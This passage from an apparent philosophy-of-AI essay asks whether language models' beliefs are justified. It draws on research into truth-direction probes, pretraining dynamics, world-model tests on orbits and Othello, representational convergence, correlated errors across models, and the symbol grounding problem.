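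Co-occurrence can explain why a model separates statements into two groups, but not why the "true" group contains mostly true statements. That happens because most writers are right about most things. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* is consistent with this explanation, since it reports that models trained on equal amounts of the truth and a consistent false rule generally showed no preference for the truth.

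### Truthful sources as a recognisable type

A model might also pick out reliable sources by how they write. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn clusters of sources, called personas. Outlets that are right about vaccines tend to be right about other things and to write alike, for example in a formal style. A model that has grouped them can recognise the type from a few sentences and continue the text in the same vein, even on a subject it has seen little of. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that fits what most experts in a field agree on, so this account also relies on consensus, though among experts.

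"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" tested the idea on Alpaca, a small chat model, with questions from TruthfulQA. A probe that received only the activations for a question could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be truthful. The model had not yet answered, so the probe could not have been detecting whether the answer was true. Something in the question, such as its style or a false assumption, must have already made a truthful answer more or less likely.

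They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. Its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selects a truthful persona that the model already had. This is reasonable, but "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to deny things. On a second set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

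They also trained small models on equations from four artificial sources. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose at random which one counted as true. When two sources were reliably "truthful" across all operators and two reliably "untruthful", a probe could predict whether a model's next answer would be truthful. The probe's predictions were less accurate when each source was truthful about different operators. So the models needed consistent sources to form a general notion of truthfulness. But because the choice of true meanings was random, swapping the labels of the two groups would have made no difference to the models. They had learned which sources go together, as with the rumour and encyclopedia pages.

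Judging a source by its type is a reasonable method, much like trusting a medical journal over an anonymous blog. It works as long as most text written in the style of reliable sources comes from reliable sources. It fails when someone writes falsehoods in that style, as Slocum and colleagues did.

### What truth directions respond to

A truth direction in a large model might respond to whether a statement is true, whether it agrees with what most texts say, or whether it is written in the style of reliable sources. These properties coincide for most statements, so the informative tests use statements for which they differ.

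Changing a statement's form without changing its meaning tests whether a probe is relying on style. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so poor results couldn't be due to testing a probe on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. On simple statements in their original form, probes for one Llama model reached an AUC of at least 0.96. In all four families of models, the separation got worse as the statements looked less like the model's training text, even for questions that the model answered correctly. Part of the decline may be because garbled sentences are harder to read, as they are for people. But the French sentences weren't garbled, so the directions probably depend partly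 on familiar wording.

Negation reverses a statement's truth while leaving most of its words in place. The failure that Herrmann and Levinstein found with negated sentences depends on which layer of the network is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer model, the AUC was close to 0, so the probes systematically mistook true statements for false ones. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence well.

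A likely reason is that the early layers detect whether "Paris" and the country's name belong together, much as the small transformer compares a subject with an attribute. "Paris" and "Australia" don't belong together, so the early signal indicates falsehood even though the sentence is true. By the middle layers, the network has apparently combined the mismatch with the "not". This is some of the better evidence that truth directions reflect the truth of whole statements and not just familiar pairs of words.

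The same probes did badly when the model had to count or calculate. Probes trained on simple facts could not reliably judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" when the list had five cities, and true and false equations with two or three operations overlapped heavily. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also finds that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, which would explain why a probe trained on one task often fails on another.

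Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) also separated true statements from false ones in the other four. It performed close to chance when the model changed its answer to please a user, but a probe trained on every kind of case did well on all of them. In a smaller model, pushing the activations along the general direction made correct answers slightly less likely relative to wrong ones, while most of the specialised directions helped. A researcher can therefore find a general truth direction that the model may not use when it answers.

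One of the fictional statements was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Nobody carried any such ring, but *The Lord of the Rings* says that Frodo did, and every text about the book agrees. A probe trained on facts about the world that also accepts this statement looks like a detector of what the relevant texts agree on. (A person taking a quiz would also mark it "true", so this is suggestive at most.)

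Other researchers, like Slocum and colleagues, have changed the texts a model learns from. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described different invented "worlds". A truth direction found in the original model, using only sentences about cities and Spanish translations, was applied unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. It still separated ordinary true and false statements, with a median AUC of 0.96. For claims about the invented worlds, scores along this direction followed each copy's documents. Negating the claims of the world a copy had trained on lowered the score, and negating the claims of the other worlds raised it, in all 12 cases that could be tested.

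Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as figures such as Darwin, then scored falsehoods that were the consensus of the period, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The role-play raised the scores of the old beliefs by only 0.05, so a model can speak as Darwin with little change along its truth direction. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious had a larger effect, raising the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

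After the role-play training, the period's mistaken beliefs scored 0.43, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. Claims that were accepted in the period and are still accepted scored 0.86. So a model that had never played Darwin already scored his period's mistakes well above ordinary falsehoods. We would expect this if the direction partly reflects how often people have asserted a claim, though claims about the aether may just be harder for the model to classify than the simple statements used to set the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that such probes may track coherence or likelihood.

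Together, the tests are evidence that truth directions reflect more than style, because the middle layers handle negation and the directions carry over between very different subjects. But the copies trained on invented worlds are fairly strong evidence that the directions don't track truth where it differs from consensus. It would be hard to show with any probe that they do, since researchers can check a probe only on settled claims.

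### Truth and what sounds true

Popular belief and expert opinion sometimes differ, however, and in those cases researchers can check which one a model follows. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave base models a list of claims with the answers filled in. Each claim was plainly true or plainly false, like "The Renaissance began in Japan". Answering "true" to what is true and answering "true" to what sounds true would both fit every example. The models then had to judge 287 surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". The two rules give opposite answers on these claims.

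Wen and colleagues repeated the test on copies saved throughout the pretraining of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. The models switched back and forth between preferring what sounds true and preferring what is true, even after trillions of tokens, while the loss stayed smooth. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it in several other tests. In one, the answers to a list of subtractions happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the model had to do the next subtraction instead of continuing the pattern. The largest OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

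These swings don't look like noise. The same copies performed steadily on ten ordinary datasets, and the swings remained when Wen and colleagues measured probabilities instead of counting right answers. One further training step, even a large one, changed the results very little, so the models weren't changing erratically from step to step. Averaging the weights of five successive copies reduced the swings in the subtraction test but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which methods prevail. Larger models used the general methods more often, but they showed the same swings on harder tasks.

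The test shows which rule a model learned from the examples, so failing it doesn't show that the model believes frogs are reptiles. The same copy might call them amphibians if asked in another way. The instability is therefore in how readily a model applies the idea of truth when the idea of plausibility would fit the examples equally well.

Even so, this is a problem for the third step of the vindicating argument, that pretraining tends to produce models that represent the facts. Copies with nearly the same loss differed in whether they followed truth or plausibility, so a low loss is no sign that a model follows truth. Developers also decide when to stop pretraining without using this test, so whether they end up with a copy that follows truth is partly luck.

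How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose truth and plausibility agree on 95% of the claims users ask about. A copy that follows plausibility will be right about those and wrong about the other 5%. Averaged over all claims, the training process is reliable whichever copy it produces. But on the 5%, where users most need help, whether the copy is right depends on where training stopped. A reliabilist could fairly call the model's ordinary beliefs justified without saying the same of its surprising ones, even when those are true.

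A defender might reply that we should judge the training that produced the one copy people use. That copy has settled dispositions, which may be good, but we can only find out by testing it. The test results then support its beliefs, and the account of its origin adds little. If a factory made some thermometers that respond to the room and others that always show the usual temperature for the date, knowing which factory made yours wouldn't tell you which kind you had.

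Developers may also be able to improve the process. Wen and colleagues resumed pretraining one copy on data they had selected for its effect on the subtraction test. Depending on the selection, the model settled into either doing the subtraction or continuing the pattern. The experiment didn't test truth and plausibility, but if the same method works for them, developers could make a model follow the truth reliably. A careless choice of data could also make it follow what sounds true just as reliably, and developers might not be able to tell from the loss.

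## Whether accurate prediction yields a correct model of the world

Copies of a model with nearly the same loss can differ in whether they follow truth or plausibility. Even so, it is natural to infer that a model that predicts well must have the right picture of what it predicts, and the third step of the vindicating argument relies on this inference. Philosophers of science have long argued over the same inference about scientific theories, and researchers have recently tested it on networks that learn to predict the motion of planets and the moves in board games.

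### Why successful theories succeed

In 1846 astronomers used Newton's theory and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and they found Neptune close to that spot. This would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing like gravity existed. Hilary Putnam argued more generally in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument.

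Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that the success of science can be explained without assuming its theories are true. We don't have to credit mice with a correct theory of cats to explain why they run from them, because mice that failed to run left few descendants. Scientists likewise throw out theories that predict badly, so the theories they keep predict well. He held that accepting a theory requires believing what it implies about observable things, but not that the hidden causes it describes exist.

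His account fits the training of neural networks even better than it fits science. Pretraining selects directly for predictive accuracy, so a successfully trained network will predict well whether or not its model of the world is correct.

Defenders of the no-miracles argument object that selection explains too little. If a club admits only people with red hair, the rule explains why every member has red hair, but not why Arthur, a member, has it. Something about Arthur explains that, and something about a particular network must explain why it predicts well. I think this is right, but a correct picture of the world is only one possible explanation. Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, and an experiment found the spot. Physicists of the time took the waves to be vibrations in an aether, which doesn't exist. In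 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used cases like this to argue against the view that successful theories are getting closer to the truth.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about new kinds of question. A predictor that has merely survived selection should keep doing well at the task it was selected for. One with the right picture should also do well on other questions about the same things. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, and Newton's law of gravitation also accounts for the tides and the fall of an apple. So one way to find out what a good predictor has learned is to give it a new task that anyone with the right picture would find easy.

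### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets and followed Newton's laws, except that the simulation left out the tiny pull of the planets on one another. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so that every coordinate became a token. The training data contained 10 million of these sequences, about 20 billion tokens in all.

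On solar systems that were not in its training data, the model predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. The model did much better than repeating a planet's last position, and it could trace long orbits accurately.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to output this force. They began with our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points on the planets' orbits, and the model predicted the force at the other points poorly. The 1% was enough, because a crude method that looked up the two most similar cases did well with the same data when given the true masses, positions and velocities.

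They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran the program on the model's predictions for five separate samples of solar systems and got a different law for each.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the model's forces |
|---|---|
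| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether. The same program recovered Newton's law in every sample when the forces came from a predictor that had the true state of each system. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no law, so I think the network more likely had no law of force than five different ones. The formulas would then be the closest fits to predictions that follow no single law.

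A fair objection to this experiment is that nobody could work out a planet's mass, or the force on it, from these positions alone, because a heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit move in the same way. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, and in the larger test they gave the model two force readings from every system it had to extrapolate to. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions around each other do reveal the masses. The formula that fitted the forces this model predicted was m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance, as it should, but is still wrong.

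### The inductive bias probe

Data usually fit several patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind it favours. Vafa and colleagues use this bias to test for a world model without picking a quantity such as force. They reason that someone with a picture of how things work will use it to generalise from a small amount of new information.

Suppose you tell a chess player that certain positions are "blue", giving no reason. You then show the player one of the blue positions again, reached by a different order of moves. A player who thinks in terms of the board will call it blue because it is the same position, but one who thinks in terms of lists of moves may not.

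The inductive bias probe does this to a network many times. The experimenter first has to specify a candidate world model, which groups the inputs into states. In Othello, where two players place and flip black and white discs on 64 squares, the state is the board, and many sequences of moves lead to the same one. The experimenter then labels each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled examples, and looks at the labels it gives to other sequences. The experimenter repeats this 100 times, with a fresh random labelling each time. The probe measures whether the network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same board (respecting state) and whether, across the labellings, it treats different boards differently (distinguishing state). On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because there is no correct label for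 a board that wasn't among the examples.

Researchers had earlier found that they could decode the state of the Othello board from the activations of a transformer trained to predict moves. That shows the activations contain this information, and the probe tests whether the network uses it when it learns something new.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks of five designs on 20 million Othello games. The networks' preferred next move was legal at least about 90% of the time, but they did poorly on the probe. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not made this transformer rely more on the state of the board. Results were more mixed for the other designs. Training raised one older type of network's score for respecting state from 0.23 to 0.63 but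 lowered its score for distinguishing state from 0.99 to 0.80.

They did much better in a simpler world, where an agent steps left or right along a line of two to five positions. Scores were high with two positions and dropped as the number rose.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned some of the networks to output the board, to find out what the networks had been using in its place. The resulting boards often had mistakes, but the mistaken boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered just enough of the board to determine the legal next moves. A modified probe supported this conclusion for all five designs, since a network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

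You would expect this from the loss. Telling apart two boards that allow the same moves doesn't help the network predict which moves are legal now. The difference may matter a few moves later, but by then the network can go through the list of moves again and work out what it needs. The shortcut is a disadvantage when the task changes. Networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning other facts about the board, such as which colour had more discs.

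### Kepler's picture and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) suspected that the orbit model had failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They changed three things, none of which built the law of gravity into the network.

The first was the division of space into 7,000 bins. A network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the original model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its internal codes had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that represents positions this imprecisely is unlikely to learn a force that depends on distance, so Liu and colleagues gave theirs the coordinates as plain numbers.

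Representing positions as plain numbers caused a different problem. The network predicted each position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors grew, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. It then predicted better than networks that used bins.

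The last change was to the length of the window of past positions that the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A network given only the current and previous positions can't improve on the straight line unless it works out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. For a network given a hundred positions, it is easier to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, since an ellipse with the sun at one focus is fixed by three numbers (its size, shape and orientation).

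Networks with the two windows did differ in this way. Liu and colleagues tested whether the force and the ellipse's dimensions could be read linearly from the networks' activations.

| Window | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With the short window, the network learned something close to Newton's picture, and with the long window it learned Kepler's. The long window gave more accurate predictions far ahead, apparently because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Anyone choosing between the two networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the long-window network, which fits curves.

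This doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, since the new test was easier. Every planet orbited a single fixed mass, so there were no masses to infer and the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues also only read the force off the activations, and nobody ran the inductive bias probe on these networks. The contrast between the windows is still good evidence that a general-purpose transformer can come to represent the force behind the motion, and that a design detail can determine whether it does.

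### Observations and causes

So accurate prediction gives good support to some of what a model has learned and much weaker support to the rest. The orbit model was trained to forecast positions, and its forecasts remained accurate for solar systems outside its training data. On Goldman's theory, these forecasts are justified, at least for systems like those in the training data. Van Fraassen could agree, since they are claims about what an observer would see.

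Accurate prediction doesn't give the same support to the model's beliefs about force. A network can predict positions almost perfectly using Newton's laws, Kepler's laws, or perhaps a patchwork that matches neither, so its accuracy can't by itself justify any of them. To vindicate a belief about a hidden cause, you also need a reason to think that the learner's inductive bias suits the subject. Liu and colleagues could choose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law relates a planet's next position to its last two. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that knowledge. The choice also doesn't carry over to language, where the end of a sentence can depend on something many pages back.

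(Kepler's picture isn't false. Planets in these simulations do follow ellipses. But it would let an astronomer down when a comet passes close to Jupiter, and Newton's wouldn't.)

A language model's observations are texts, and their causes include the facts that lead people to write them. Writers state many of these facts outright, but others can only be inferred from their effects. Suppose two diseases have different causes, but doctors describe them in the same words and give the same treatment. A model that predicts medical notes perfectly could fail to distinguish the two diseases, much as the Othello networks treated different boards alike when those boards allowed the same moves.

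Today's chatbots have some idea of gravity. They can state Newton's law and apply it to a new problem, having learned it from what people had written. The orbit transformer was not trained on physics books. When people have already found a hidden cause by experiment and reasoning, a model can learn it from their testimony, with the strengths and weaknesses of testimony. The orbit experiments bear on causes that a model would have to discover through prediction alone.

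### The argument from convergence

When nobody knows the right answer, agreement among different learners might be a sign that their inductive biases are suitable. If networks with different designs and training data end up with the same model of the world, perhaps that is because there is one world and they are all getting closer to describing it accurately.

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola gave this argument its best-known form in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Their evidence was that models trained on text and models trained on images organised the same material in increasingly similar ways as they became more capable. They argued that this should be expected because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks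 tend towards simple solutions.

They also proposed something definite for the models to converge on. For two events a and b, the pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))),

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If a tenth of scenes contain sand, a tenth contain sea and a twentieth contain both, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5. Huh and colleagues showed that if every kind of data records the same events one for one, the table of these values is the same for pictures and for text, and that ideal learners of a certain type would all reproduce it.

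Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, find that assumption implausible because a great deal of writing doesn't record observations. Text also overreports some events, such as dying, and underreports others, such as breathing. They separate several claims that the Platonic hypothesis conflates: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, and that it captures reality at its most fundamental level. They accept the first and reject the last. Representations can share structure even for things that don't exist, such as dragons. "Dragon" is near "serpent" and "monster" in a representation of English words, and the Portuguese words are arranged in the same way. Pictures of dragons are also represented near pictures of serpents.

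The evidence for convergence has also weakened under closer examination. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two standard ways of measuring similarity give large models higher scores. Large models typically represent each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers and few items, even unrelated representations score as somewhat similar. Large models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which improves by chance as the number of pairs grows.

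Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. Given 1,024 pictures with their captions, they repeatedly mixed up which caption belonged to which picture and recomputed the whole measurement, including the search for the best pair of layers. That shows how high the score gets when there is nothing to find. They took the level that only 5% of shuffles would exceed as the new zero and rescaled the rest:

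corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20, even though the large models look more alike on raw scores.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a language model with an image model. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the similarities among all the items at once. The correlation between its scores and the capability of the language model fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. About 1% of the neighbours would match by chance. So as language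 models become more capable, the items they place close together increasingly match those in image models, although Gröger and colleagues found that the distances between items don't.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., September 2026) is a follow-up that separates two differences the earlier comparison had mixed up. One measure was local and the others global, but the local measure also ignored distances while the global ones depended on them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances too. For each model, it links all 1,024 items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two models' networks share. This measure also rose with capability, and it ranked the 204 pairings almost identically to the neighbour measure, with a rank correlation of 0.968. When the lengths of the shared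 links also had to match, the scores fell. Some drop was inevitable under a stricter test, but the rise with capability also flattened.

Capable models therefore converge on which things are related, but not on exactly how closely. This is some evidence against the suggestion that each network has its own private patchwork, but it doesn't show that the shared relations are accurate. Huh and colleagues linked their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view of science that Laudan attacked. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that alignment can't show what the aligned states represent. If two models each have a state that responds both to dogs and to horses in bad light, the states will match perfectly, but the match won't show whether either model has mistaken a horse for a dog.

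### Agreement between witnesses

People are right to trust a report more when a second witness confirms it, as long as the second witness didn't get the story from the first. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its news was true, but the extra copies add no evidence because they all repeat the same report.

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Two witnesses answer multiple-choice questions with four options, and each is right 70% of the time. If they are independent and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they are both right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%. So when they agree, they are right 49 times out of 52.

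| How the witnesses are related | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 3% | 94% |
| Err independently, but choose the same wrong option 60% of the time | 49% | 5.4% | 90% |
| Also both wrong on 20% of questions, instead of 9% | 60% | 12% | 83% |
| One copies the other | 70% | 30% | 70% |

In the last row the second witness adds nothing, and a hundred more copies would add nothing either.

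Language models share some of their errors but not all. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (random choice would give 33%) and 42% of the time on the other (random choice would give 13%). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so agreement between different companies' models is not always independent evidence that an answer is correct.

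Some of this agreement would occur among independent people too, because test writers choose tempting wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for each model's habits in choosing wrong options and still finds excess agreement. When GPT-4.1 and either of two Claude models both answered a difficult science question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 67% to 71% of the time, against an expected 31% to 38%. These figures come from only 14 or 15 questions per pair, and the excess for a third Claude model wasn't statistically significant.

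Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, applied a stricter correction to 38 models on ten benchmarks. They estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the mistakes of all the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike, judged by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. For the least alike pairs it was 0.086. These figures are small, but they measure only what two models share beyond what models in general share. The correction treats a mistake that every model makes as background, so the figures leave out misconceptions common to all the models, which should worry anyone who relies on their agreement.

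Models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

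Models also make correlated errors when they judge which of two answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open model of the same kind was only 0.07, so more independent judges can be found, though the open models were less accurate.

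*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. I would discount this somewhat. The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so any two who sensibly call an upset unlikely will both be wrong when it happens, even if they made their forecasts independently. Spiro also compared the models' errors by topic with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed and found a correlation of 0.87. That would fit with models having inherited people's biases from their text, but it rests on five topics.

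*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement among models can be a better sign of a correct answer than the scores of a model trained specially to grade reasoning. This makes sense when the models make different errors, but agreement is unreliable when they have all learned the same habit. In one chemistry problem, all four models on the panel gave the energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was the energy per gram. The shared habit was harmless here but might not be in a subject full of popular myths.

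For the same reason, convergence counts for more when the models learned from different sources. Two language models were mostly trained on the same web text, so their agreement about a myth shows little beyond the myth's popularity. Agreement with an image model trained only on photographs is stronger evidence, because a camera records a harbour whatever people have written about harbours. Some of the image models in the convergence studies were trained on pictures with captions or labels, which people wrote. Others were trained only on pictures, and their maps of what is related to what also matched those of the language models better than chance. This supports a language model's grasp of which visible things resemble one another, but gives very little support to its beliefs about treaties or birthdays, which don't show up in photographs.

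## Learning from text without contact with the world

A model trained only on text can't check what it learns against photographs or the world itself. People raise two objections on this basis, often without separating them. Suppose such a model outputs "Uranium is denser than lead". According to the content objection, the model's word "uranium" isn't about uranium or anything else, so the sentence expresses no belief, true or false. According to the evidence objection, the model does have a belief about uranium, but contact with uranium could never have corrected it.

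The evidence objection gives a reason to doubt that a model's beliefs are reliable. If the content objection is right, the model's states are not about anything, so it has no beliefs. Goldman's test measures the share of a process's beliefs that are true, so it could not be applied to such a model. That would defeat the vindicating argument, but it would not help a debunker either, because a birthday the model made up would no longer count as a mistake.

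### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the worry behind the content objection in 1990, as the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner can look up one string of characters and find others, but nothing in the dictionary connects any of them to a horse or a river. Harnad's target was programs that handled symbols by explicit rules. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but it gets them from text, so it seems to be in the same position as the learner.

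Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. As Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they distinguish form, any observable realisation of language such as marks or bytes, from meaning, which relates form to something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Bender and Koller illustrate the distinction with a story that Gomes and Shyam (2024) also discuss in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. Two people stranded on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing about life on land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies more and more accurately. Bender and Koller claim that it will never grasp what the words mean, however good its predictions get. The octopus eventually poses as one of the islanders and fails when the other,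 facing an angry bear, asks how to defend herself with some sticks.

A chatbot answers the question about the bear quite well. The comparison with the octopus is not quite fair, because the octopus overheard only two people and a chatbot has learned from millions, many of whom wrote about bears. Still, the content objection denies that the chatbot's word "bear" is about bears, and good advice doesn't show that it is.

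Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the same conclusion from two premises. The first is that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions, and the second is that language models can't have such intentions. To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the equipment, which would make her statement true. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because a speaker's intentions also determine which conventions apply. For example, "boot"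 means footwear to a Canadian and may mean the back of a car to a British speaker.

For the second premise, Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only of the network's input. In later layers the representation depends on the surrounding words, so the state for "bat" after "cricket" differs from the state after "fruit". They allow that intentions can be implicit, and that Sita's consists in her concept of the animal, not her concept of the equipment, leading her to say "bat". A model could have something similar, and researchers could look for it. Their other argument is harder to answer. The same kind of network can learn from amino acid sequences or brain scans, and they see nothing in it that registers that its vectors encode language, let alone animals.

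Hattangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the output mentions a bat, you take "bat" to mean the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. They call a meaning that readers supply in this way, by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words, "ersatz meaning". Even if a model's outputs have only ersatz meaning, you can still ask how often they are true as readers interpret them. The vindicating argument would then have to be about those interpretations, much as we can call a thermometer reliable without crediting it with beliefs.

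### Reference at second hand

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) gives the best-known reply to the content objection. In its example, ants at a picnic happen to make a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

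Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, so his knowledge of Peano can't explain why his use of the name refers to Peano. On the account that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back, through a chain of earlier uses, to Peano. Deference to experts can also determine what a word refers to, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech. A model's training text is full of words with such histories, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model doesn't learn from form alone, even if it has no access to the histories.

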